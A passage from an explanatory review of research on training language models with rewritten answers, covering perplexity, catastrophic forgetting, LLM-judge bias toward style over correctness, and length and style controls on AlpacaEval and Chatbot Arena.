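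This result has a possible confound, because only 73.7% of the GSM8K rewrites were usable and the discarded problems may have been the ones least suited to teaching Mistral. In algebra, where only 24% were usable, Ren and colleagues also trained Mistral on the human solutions to the same problems, and it scored 17.4%. The 2.2-point difference between that score and the score from training on the rewrites is too small to mean much with 752 test problems.

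The last row shows that content still matters. Mistral's own answers should be the most familiar to it, but on ECQA, training on them worked much worse than training on human explanations. Ren and colleagues read these answers and found that many reached the right choice through bad reasoning.

Perplexity also fails as a predictor in some of their own results. GPT-4's rewrites of the human algebra solutions had a perplexity of 3.51 and took Mistral to 31.0%, while GPT-4's step-by-step solutions were more familiar, with a perplexity of 2.25, but took it only to 23.9%. On GSM8K, GPT-4's rewrites were slightly less familiar than the human originals but still worked better. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a modified measure called self-aligned perplexity.

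The ordinary measure, perplexity under the base model, is a better predictor over larger collections of training data. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) reports that low perplexity predicted improvement better than either answer length or similarity between the training data and the test. This is a correlation across different datasets, so familiar subject matter may explain part of it.

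The results of one study of legal summaries are harder to explain by the strength of the teacher. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) compares students trained on summaries by Qwen3-14B, GPT-5-mini and human experts. The students trained on Qwen3-14B's summaries did best. Those summaries also had the lowest median perplexity, between 9.7 and 19.3 depending on the student, while the experts' summaries ranged from 34.1 to 76.5. The students belonged to the same model family as Qwen3-14B, which probably explains the low perplexity.

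A rewriter from another model family can also make text more familiar to a model, though the amount varies. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured how perplexity under GPT-2, an old and much smaller model, changed when three current models rewrote personal narratives. It fell from 22.8 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites but only to 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. It would therefore help a developer who wants familiar answers to measure their perplexity with the student model.

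### How a poor fit can overwrite abilities

Training on unfamiliar answers can damage abilities unrelated to the task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.3% to 25.8% after it trained on the human explanations in ECQA, which contain no math problems. After training on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions, it rose to 46.2%. The human explanations were less familiar to Mistral, with a perplexity of 51.3 compared with about 6 for GPT-4's.

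The usual explanation is that improbable tokens cause large updates to parameters that the student's other abilities also depend on. Training on an answer full of odd phrasing therefore changes the student a lot just to reproduce the phrasing. If the student would have written nearly the same words, the updates are small and mostly concern the answer's new content.

Length complicates the ECQA example. The human explanations averaged 74 tokens and GPT-4's 177, so Mistral may have learned from the human ones to answer briefly and skip its working in math. But neither brevity nor high perplexity explains why Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell from 35% to 13.5% after it trained on a more detailed GPT-4 version of the human explanations, which averaged 323 tokens and had a perplexity of only 5.08.

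It may seem odd that learning to phrase correct answers differently could produce wrong ones. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that it can, in a very simple model. The model chooses a single token, and several tokens express each possible answer, as "4" and "four" do. For an input *x*, the score of token *a* has two parts:

$$\text{score}(a) = \langle \alpha_{\text{answer}(a)}, x \rangle + \langle \beta_a, x \rangle$$

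The first part is the same however an answer is worded, and the second is the preference for one wording over another. The model outputs the token with the highest sum of the two parts.

In an invented example, a model scores "4" and "four" at 1.0 and "5" and "five" at 0.8 on a sum whose answer is four, so it answers correctly. It then trains on other problems whose answers are all correct, but where the teacher strongly prefers "five" to "5" and has no preference between "4" and "four". If this training raises the score of "five" on the original sum by 0.5 and lowers that of "5" by the same amount, the two still average 0.8. But "five" now scores 1.3, higher than either correct answer, so the model gets the sum wrong.

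Liang and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning causes errors on the old task for some period of training if the student starts out perfect and with no preference among expressions, the new task's inputs are off-center in a certain sense, and the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. Under the same conditions, reinforcement learning that rewards any correct expression causes no errors on the old task if it follows the exact gradient.

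In their simulations, the difference vanished when the teacher had no stylistic preference. The difference is also temporary in theory, because the errors disappear again if training on the whole distribution continues long enough in small enough steps. Unlike the model in the proof, a real language model writes many tokens and changes its internal representations as it trains, so the proof shows that style *can* do this kind of damage but not how often it does.

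### Fitting the answers to the student

If a poor fit causes forgetting, better-fitting rewrites should reduce it. In the simplest method, self-distillation fine-tuning, the student rewrites the answers from a fixed prompt, much as Mistral did. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, point out that the student is given the original answer when it rewrites, but only the question during training. The wording may therefore be natural for a revision but quite unnatural as a reply to the question.

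They therefore trained a rewriter by reinforcement learning, starting from a copy of the student. The reward for each rewrite is

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\,(1 + \lambda_1 r_{\text{fit}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{div}})$$

The first term, *r*_task, is 1 if the final answer is right and another model accepts the reasoning, and 0 otherwise, so a wrong rewrite gets no reward. The fit term rises with the probability that the original student assigns to the rewrite given only the question. The diversity term favors rewrites that differ in meaning from the others for the same problem, and the two λs set the weights. If a finished rewrite fails the check, the student trains on the original solution.

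Wang and colleagues used this rewriter on 50,000 math problems. The table gives average accuracy on five math tests and on three general tests, which either contain no math subsets or cover many subjects.

| Training solutions | Llama 3.2 1B, math | Llama 3.2 1B, general | Llama 3.2 3B, math | Llama 3.2 3B, general | Mistral 7B, math | Mistral 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 27.3% | 18.9% | 45.2% | 10.6% | 40.5% |
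| Original | 15.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% | 37.3% | 15.4% | 32.8% |
| Self-rewritten, fixed prompt | 13.8% | 23.8% | 19.8% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 35.4% |
| Trained rewriter | 15.1% | 25.9% | 21.1% | 43.2% | 16.5% | 37.6% |

Every student forgot less with the trained rewriter's solutions. The fit seems responsible for much of this, because the 3B model's general score was only 39.4% when Wang and colleagues removed the fit term from the reward. The math results support the third view less. Both Llama models learned slightly more math from the original solutions, and only Mistral learned more from the rewritten ones. So in these experiments, good wording protected old abilities much more reliably than it helped the student learn new ones.

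Removing the diversity term lowered the 3B model's math score by about a point. Such a small drop is only weak evidence against the idea that uniform answers are best. Nobody has compared the automatic check of the reasoning with human judgments, so it may have missed some faulty solutions.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, had less success with plain self-rewriting. Across three small models and five subject areas, it raised average accuracy in the trained subject by 0.3 points for two models and lowered it by 0.6 for the third. Their method, RAFT, keeps a rewrite only if a similarity measure suggests that its meaning is intact. Another model then merges the rewrite with the original answer, and judges choose the best of several merged versions. RAFT also changes the training so that the original model keeps correcting the student on text the student writes.

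An experiment with one of the models, SmolLM3, separates the two parts.

| Training | Law | Science | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, ordinary training | 12.8% | 8.3% | 13.1% |
| Merged answers, ordinary training | 13.7% | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| Merged answers, RAFT training | 18.0% | 13.3% | 19.7% |

The new training method had a larger effect than the merged answers. The published percentages are consistent with tests of about 117 law questions and about 60 questions in each of the other subjects. If the tests were that size, using the merged answers led to exactly one more correct answer in each subject. The merged answers also raised scores on a general question-answering test by 2 to 3.5 points, which is slightly better evidence that they reduced forgetting. The full method changed the model's weights about 13% less than ordinary training did, but RAFT's training directly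 keeps the model close to the original, so the wording may have contributed little to this difference.

Training on answers that closely fit the student can also teach it less of what the developer wants. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model to show a trait, such as concern for animal welfare, on answers with matched content. The student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when it had written the answers itself, but it showed the trait more strongly when a different model had written them. This may be because some of what makes an answer unfamiliar to the student is what the answer is supposed to teach.

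Perplexity doesn't separate style from content. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, measures how much more surprising a teacher's corrections are to the student than the student's own text. The surprising passages mixed the teacher's style with its content and reasoning.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shows that treating all unfamiliar text as bad style can make training less effective. It compares ordinary training with a version that multiplies the loss on each token by the student's own probability for it, so that surprising tokens hardly count. In math, ordinary training lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average from 14.3% to 13.0%, while the weighted version raised it to 24.2%. On medical questions, ordinary training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 22.6% to 47.4%, while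 the weighted version raised it only to 38.6%. Qwen2.5-7B already scored 48.5% on those questions. Ordinary training lowered its score to 40.4%, while the weighted version lowered it only to 47.4%.

I think Llama had more to learn from the medical answers and Qwen had more to lose, though Llama's low starting score may partly reflect trouble with the answer format. Xie and colleagues suggest instead that the medical answers may have been closer to what the tests required.

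In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), the teacher and the student take turns writing each training answer. The teacher supplies the tokens that carry the capability and the student supplies the style, which is meant to keep the useful surprises and remove the rest. According to the paper, learning a foreign style is generally harmless for a base model but causes problems when earlier training has already given the student a different style. Most of the students in these experiments had been through such training, as had the Llama model that gained most from REFED.

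## Whether judges reward style over correctness

The main evidence for Reference-Level Feedback is a win rate, as it is for much of the research on rewritten answers. If judges respond mostly to wording and layout, a rewriter can raise a student's win rate without making any claim more accurate.

Feuer and colleagues tested this systematically in 2024, using Arena-Hard.

### What the judge's separate ratings show

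Feuer and colleagues changed the judge's instructions so that it compared each pair of answers on five criteria before giving its overall verdict. The tested models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny older model, to versions of GPT-4. They then calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, and averaged the results over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
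|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The overall verdict appears to be a judgment of style. But 0.881 is also a high correlation, and when models differ this much in quality, a model that is better in one respect will usually be better in most others.

A more serious problem is that the judge gives all its ratings in one reply, so they may reflect a single overall impression. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters for a century. Feuer and colleagues found a pattern consistent with it in a factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments. The ratings for correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one common factor, although the correctness ratings also varied somewhat on their own.

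The judge's instructions make a halo effect even more likely. They defined good style as varied, conversational writing that avoids long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. Yet in the printed example, the top-scoring model opens by calling the user's idea fantastic, answers mostly in lists and closes by wishing the user good luck. This model also came first on style, since the models ranked in the same order on style as they did overall. The style ratings probably reflected the judge's overall impression of the answers. If so, the 0.999 is close to a correlation of that impression with itself.

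*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 comparison of automated graders, has its judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid this. It is unclear how large the effect is in language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no credible sign that it was larger in them than in trained human essay graders, but left the question open.

### Editing the answers

Editing an answer gives better evidence than asking a judge for its reasons, because researchers know what they changed. Feuer and colleagues applied one type of edit at a time to all of the top model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

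| Edit | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

The edits differ greatly in size. In the printed example, a user wants a chatbot that can answer questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. The "wrong" version reverses one piece of advice in an answer more than a page long, so that it recommends inconsistent formatting for the extracted data. The other version is sarcastic in almost every line, because the prompt told the rewriter to try to annoy the reader. The judge's instructions also asked for a friendly tone, so the judge was right to mark sarcasm down. A fairer comparison would have put an error in every paragraph.

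The concise version also lost some substance, because the rewriter was prompted to cut helpful tips and code comments. Still, the judge was instructed that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 63%.

Even without the comparison to sarcasm, the 13% suggests that one wrong statement in a long, well-presented answer has little effect on how judges rate it. A rewriter that adds explanation can introduce such errors, and they would barely change its win rate.

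### Win rates compared with SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues also assembled SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"), which combines existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. It has about 152,000 questions with known answers.

Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human votes in Chatbot Arena but agreed only weakly with the correctness benchmarks LiveBench and HELM. The human votes agreed somewhat better with these benchmarks, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. However, the comparison covered only eight models, too few to establish that people track correctness better than the judge does.

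The results for models trained from the same base, Llama 3 8B, are more useful. Tulu is a mixture of instruction sets, and Magpie is an instruction set generated by models that were already tuned. Preference optimization is a second training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The first three score columns are accuracies in percent.

| Training | Examples | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
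|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| UltraChat | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then preference optimization | 510,000 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

The student trained on Magpie won about four times as often as the one trained on Tulu, yet it did worse on all three parts of SOS-Bench by more than the margins of error. A developer who chose by win rate would have picked the less accurate student. Preference optimization more than doubled the Magpie student's win rate, while its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The student also became safer, so preference optimization improved more than its style.

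This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on the judge's explanations or the size of an edit. It shows that win rate can rise sharply while accuracy falls, but not that the judge preferred wrong answers to right ones, because Arena-Hard and SOS-Bench use different questions.

Feuer and colleagues found that the size of the training set and the variety of its prompts were better predictors of improved SOS-Bench scores than how it was curated. Arena-Hard was the exception. Training on 2.8 million examples from a coding-focused dataset gave a coding score of 5.3%, while Meta's general-purpose tuning on about 3 million examples gave 18.3%.

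They present this result as contradicting LIMA, and it agrees with the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues measured as training sets grew. For a developer deciding whether to rewrite answers, it suggests that new and varied questions may be a better use of the budget. But these datasets differ in many ways besides size and variety, and Magpie did poorly against the smaller Tulu set, so size alone is not enough. A direct test would require rewriting the answers to a fixed set of questions, which nobody in this study did.

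### The same content with and without formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effect of formatting alone. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judges compared the two versions in both orders and could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so a judge with no preference scores zero.

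Soumik and one volunteer also chose between the versions for 30 of the pairs.

| Judge | Bias toward markdown, all pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | – | 57% |

The two people chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on about half the pairs, roughly what chance would produce. Two readers, one of them the study's author, can't show what people in general prefer. But even allowing for sampling error, their preference for markdown was well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%.

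A bias of +0.76 sounds as if formatting would overwhelm correctness, but the experiment can't show that. When the content is the same, formatting is the only thing left to decide the verdict, so even a judge that gives it little weight may choose markdown almost every time. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,C + b\,S)}}$$

where *C* is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, and *S* is 1 if only A has formatting, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise. The weights *a* and *b* determine how much the judge cares about each. With the invented values *a* = 6 and *b* = 3, the judge chooses the formatted answer 95% of the time when both are right. When the formatted answer is wrong and the plain one is right, it chooses the plain one 95% of the time. This judge has a bias of +0.9 and still puts correctness first.

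Its win rates would still be misleading. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 80, and each is the only one right on another 10. If only one model uses formatting, it wins about 87% of the comparisons despite having the same accuracy. When questions are easier, both models are right more often, so the win rate depends more on presentation. This probably happened with REFED's student on AlpacaEval.

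Testing whether a real judge gives more weight to style or correctness requires pairs of answers in which the two conflict. Raghavendra and colleagues' GSM8K comparison comes close to such a test. GPT-4o usually preferred the much less accurate student, so it must often have chosen a wrong answer over a right one. GPT-4o also had the weakest preference for markdown of the judges in Soumik's test, so a weak preference for markdown doesn't guarantee that a judge will favor correct answers.

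Of the remedies Soumik tried, telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the bias most consistently, but only from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a test that pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficial appeal. The other judges gained at most four points on that test.

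A combined method added ratings on five criteria and ran each comparison in both orders, calling a tie if the verdicts differed. It raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%. But Claude's bias toward markdown rose slightly, to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often without becoming less sensitive to formatting. The combined method also lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%, so developers can't assume a remedy will help on every kind of comparison.

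### Judges released in 2026

Soumik ran these tests in 2025, and judges have since changed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five recent judges in October 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers took pairs of answers in which one was better and changed the presentation of one answer. The table gives the percentage of verdicts for the better answer, with GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison.

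| Judges and change | Before | Change made to the worse answer | Change made to the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 median, emotional tone | 97 | 99 | 30 |
| 2026 median, padding | 97 | 98 | 85 |
| 2026 median, invented citation | 67 | 89 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, emotional tone | 87 | 82 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, padding | 86 | 72 | 95 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, invented citation | 59 | 47 | 65 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave higher scores for padding and invented citations, while the new judges give lower scores for both. A rewriter that only makes answers longer should therefore gain less from a current judge than from an old one. The invented citations were often absurd (one attributes a remark about birds leaving the nest to Nelson Mandela), so the lower scores for them may be justified.

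Tone had the most striking effect. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote answers to math and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When it rewrote the better answer this way, the typical judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Even the cheerful version changed the verdict 44% of the time, so adding warmth to an answer doesn't reliably make judges prefer it.

However, both answers in these pairs were correct and differed only in clarity and coherence. A judge might, for example, choose between an angry explanation and a slangy one. The emotional rewrites may also have made the better answers less clear, and Lukassen and colleagues did not have people check the rewrites. So the experiment shows that tone can outweigh other qualities of presentation, but not that it outweighs correctness.

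Another of their tests changed the substance of the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo replaced that answer's reasoning with nonsense but kept the final result. The 2026 judges then switched to the other answer 89–97% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer judges did better, but the test was easy. For example, one of the broken solutions used unicorn horns and a dragon's scale to calculate the price of a pen.

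Judges do much worse with small changes in substance. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims to go beyond the evidence, for instance by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. They kept an edit only if at least two of three human annotators agreed that it had this effect. For comparison, they also edited layout, word order and tone without changing the claim. Seven judges scored each version, and the researchers used a cutoff to turn the scores into verdicts.

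With cutoffs that left the verdict unchanged for 94.5% of the surface edits, only 31.9% of the edits that changed the claim also changed the verdict. Layout edits changed it in only 2.9% of cases. Formatting hardly affected these judges, yet they missed most of the overstatements, so a judge's resistance to style doesn't show that it attends to substance. The strict cutoff accounts for some of the misses, because a score can move in the right direction without crossing it. Overstatements are also subtler than plain errors.

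Judges have improved at detecting plain errors. JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs of answers in which one is unambiguously better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports judges' agreement with its answer key as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both OpenAI models scored about 0.45 on MT-Bench, so that benchmark showed almost none of this progress. All 21 judges in the study had a measured verbosity bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench.

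A judge asked only whether an answer is accurate doesn't have to weigh style against correctness, but its strictness still depends on the prompt and the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models classify 600 question–answer pairs as accurate or not. Prompt design rarely affected how often the judges were right, but a more detailed prompt lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by as much as 56.1 points.

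This progress doesn't make older win rates more informative. REFED's scores came from GPT-4 Turbo, and Feuer and colleagues used a preview of the same model as their standard judge. Rescoring REFED's student models with a current judge would help show how much of the gain depended on the old judge's preferences.

### What human voters reward

People respond to presentation too, which weakens the defense developers often give of LLM judges, that they agree with people. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) estimated how strongly votes in Chatbot Arena favored various traits. Structured formatting came first at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16 and factual correctness at 0.11. Correctness may score lower partly because the two answers being compared often don't differ in it, or because voters can't tell which one is right.

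Features of presentation tend to occur together, so it is difficult to tell which ones matter. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from an arena backed by the French government and finds that the effects of formatting, length and language overlap considerably. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) finds that length, bold type, sentiment and how engaging an answer is relate differently to LLM judges' verdicts than to those of Chatbot Arena's human voters.

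A judge's agreement with human voters is weak evidence that it recognizes correct answers. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only surface features, and these reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could therefore match a good share of the votes without understanding the content. The voters may still have considered content, since better answers may also tend to be better presented.

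### Presentation as part of a good answer

One can reply that presentation is part of an answer's quality. Numbered steps and a short explanation help someone fix a program more than the same facts in a dense paragraph. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are meant to predict which answer people would prefer, so on this view a judge that takes clear presentation into account is working as intended.

Some of the evidence supports the reply. In Soumik's test, the preference for markdown was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where lists and headings can help. It was weakest for creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Lukassen and colleagues' judges almost always chose the clearer of two correct answers before any changes of tone, as a reader would want. They also disliked padding, which suggests that current judges value something closer to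 clarity than to length.

This justifies preferring the clearer answer when both are right, and it lets a developer say that rewriting made a student's answers more pleasant or easier to use. It doesn't justify calling the student more accurate, preferring markdown far more strongly than readers do, or choosing a well-presented wrong answer over a plain right one, as GPT-4o must often have done on GSM8K. Good presentation can even make a wrong answer more harmful, because the reader has less reason to doubt it. Readers can notice that an answer is badly organized and ask for a list, but they often can't tell when a date is wrong.

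## Ways to separate style from correctness in a score

A developer who suspects that a judge is rewarding style can adjust the judge's verdicts statistically, give the judge a good answer to compare the others with, or replace the judge with tests that have known answers. Statistical adjustments are easy to apply and widely used, but they correct only for the style features that someone has chosen to measure, and they can also remove some substance.

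### Length control in AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues designed the length-controlled win rate to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They work from verdicts that the judge has already given. For each instruction *x*, they model the probability that the tested model *m* beats the baseline *b* as

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

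The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term is the judge's general preference for one model's answers over the other's. In the length term, Δₓ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences across instructions, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's gains little from extra length. In the instruction term, γₓ measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline. This term is included because a model may, for example, do relatively well on recipes and badly on code.

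Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction using all the models on the leaderboard. They fit the other values separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the win probability for each of the 805 instructions and average the results.

In an invented example, the student has a model term of −1.0 and a φ of 0.9. Its answer to instruction A is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and its answer to B is half a standard deviation longer.

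| | Instruction A | Instruction B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model term | −1.0 | −1.0 | |
| Length term | +0.69 | +0.42 | |
| Instruction term | +0.3 | −0.3 | |
| Chance of winning, all terms | 50% | 29% | 39% |
| Chance of winning, length term set to zero | 33% | 21% | 27% |
| The same, after a change of tone worth +0.5 | 45% | 31% | 38% |

The last row shows that the method does not correct for tone. Suppose the developer rewrites the training answers in a warmer tone, and the judge's preference for the student's new tone adds 0.5 to every sum. The student's claims and answer lengths stay the same. The regression has no term for tone, so the 0.5 goes into the model term, and the length-controlled win rate rises from 27% to 38%.

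Adjusting for length also doesn't remove the effect of headings and bold type. When an answer adds a sentence of reassurance, the adjustment removes the effect of the few extra words, but not the effect of sounding reassuring. Corrected facts would raise the model term too, so the score doesn't show which of these changes happened. REFED's student wrote shorter answers after training, so length control could do little to test whether its gain came from style.

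Dubois and colleagues tested how well the method handles length by prompting the same models to be either concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise | Raw win rate, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
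| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |

The adjustment worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and well for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 2.1, asking for detail still added 12 points, compared with 15 before the adjustment. The detailed answers may have been better in ways that deserved a higher score. The regression can also miss part of the effect of length, because it estimates φ from differences among one model's own answers. If a student's answers are all longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression can't separate it from the model term.

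A safeguard against cheating has a similar effect. Someone could cut a model's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were already good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. With the penalty, the regression attributes results to the model term first and to length only afterward.

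Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although a difference of this size could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). If the increase is real, AlpacaEval's judge had favored length more than Arena voters did. The increase is weak evidence about correctness, because voters also favor longer answers.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

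Dubois and colleagues note that the same kind of regression could include other features, such as lists. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) did this for human votes.

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of many contests into a single ranking. Every model has a strength β, and the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Li and colleagues added four features of the answers, which are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

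$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \gamma_j z_j\Big)$$

Each *z* is a difference between the two answers, and each γ is the weight voters seem to give it. For length, *z* is based on the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. Li and colleagues fit the strengths β and the weights γ together, then rank the models by β alone.

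Chatbot Arena's regression uses the same style weights for every model, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient, φ, for each one. Chatbot Arena's adjustment therefore applies more reliably to a model that always writes long answers. Researchers can run the same regression on Arena-Hard by replacing the human votes with the judge's verdicts.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small models, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B reached third. Length had by far the largest effect.

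In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added tone and the number of emoji to these features. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale. The weight on length was 0.238, more than five times as large as any other. The weight was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. Emoji made almost no difference. In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the models that gave them may also have written longer answers or been better overall.

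Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies the method to a different leaderboard, on which people compare answers during ordinary conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI controls for length, markdown and loading time. The table gives the rank of four of the leaderboard's 13 models under each control.

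| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The ranking depends heavily on which features the regression includes. OpenAI's o3 often left out markdown, so it rose four places when Scale AI controlled for markdown, but did not rise when Scale AI controlled for all the features. Anyone who reports a "style-controlled" score should therefore list the features it controls for.

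On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, style control seems to be the default for text in 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced in August 2025 that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes differently there. This implies that other leaderboards were already using style control. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In May 2026, it also began correcting for voters' tendency, in a new type of comparison, to favor the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

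### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and entered a different version from the downloadable one, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", in Chatbot Arena. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from LMArena, the organization behind the site, that the entry was customized "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules.

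The experimental version was one of two models that Chen and colleagues singled out for dropping in rank when they controlled for length, formatting, tone and emoji together. Length had by far the largest weight, so it may explain much of the drop. Five months later, the downloadable version ranked last of 13 on Scale AI's leaderboard before style control and 12th after it. That comparison is rough because the voters were different and some competitors were newer.

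The episode showed that a developer can tune a model specifically for what voters like, and that model's ranking may then be a poor guide to the model people get. It did not establish that the experimental version was less accurate than the released one. A developer who rewrites training answers and keeps whatever raises the win rate is doing something similar, even without intending to mislead anyone.

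Arena's current rules, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a developer that gives the public early access to a model on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the planned release. If it turns out to be different, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results privately, so they can choose the variant that voters like best, as long as they release that one.

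### When controlling for style removes substance

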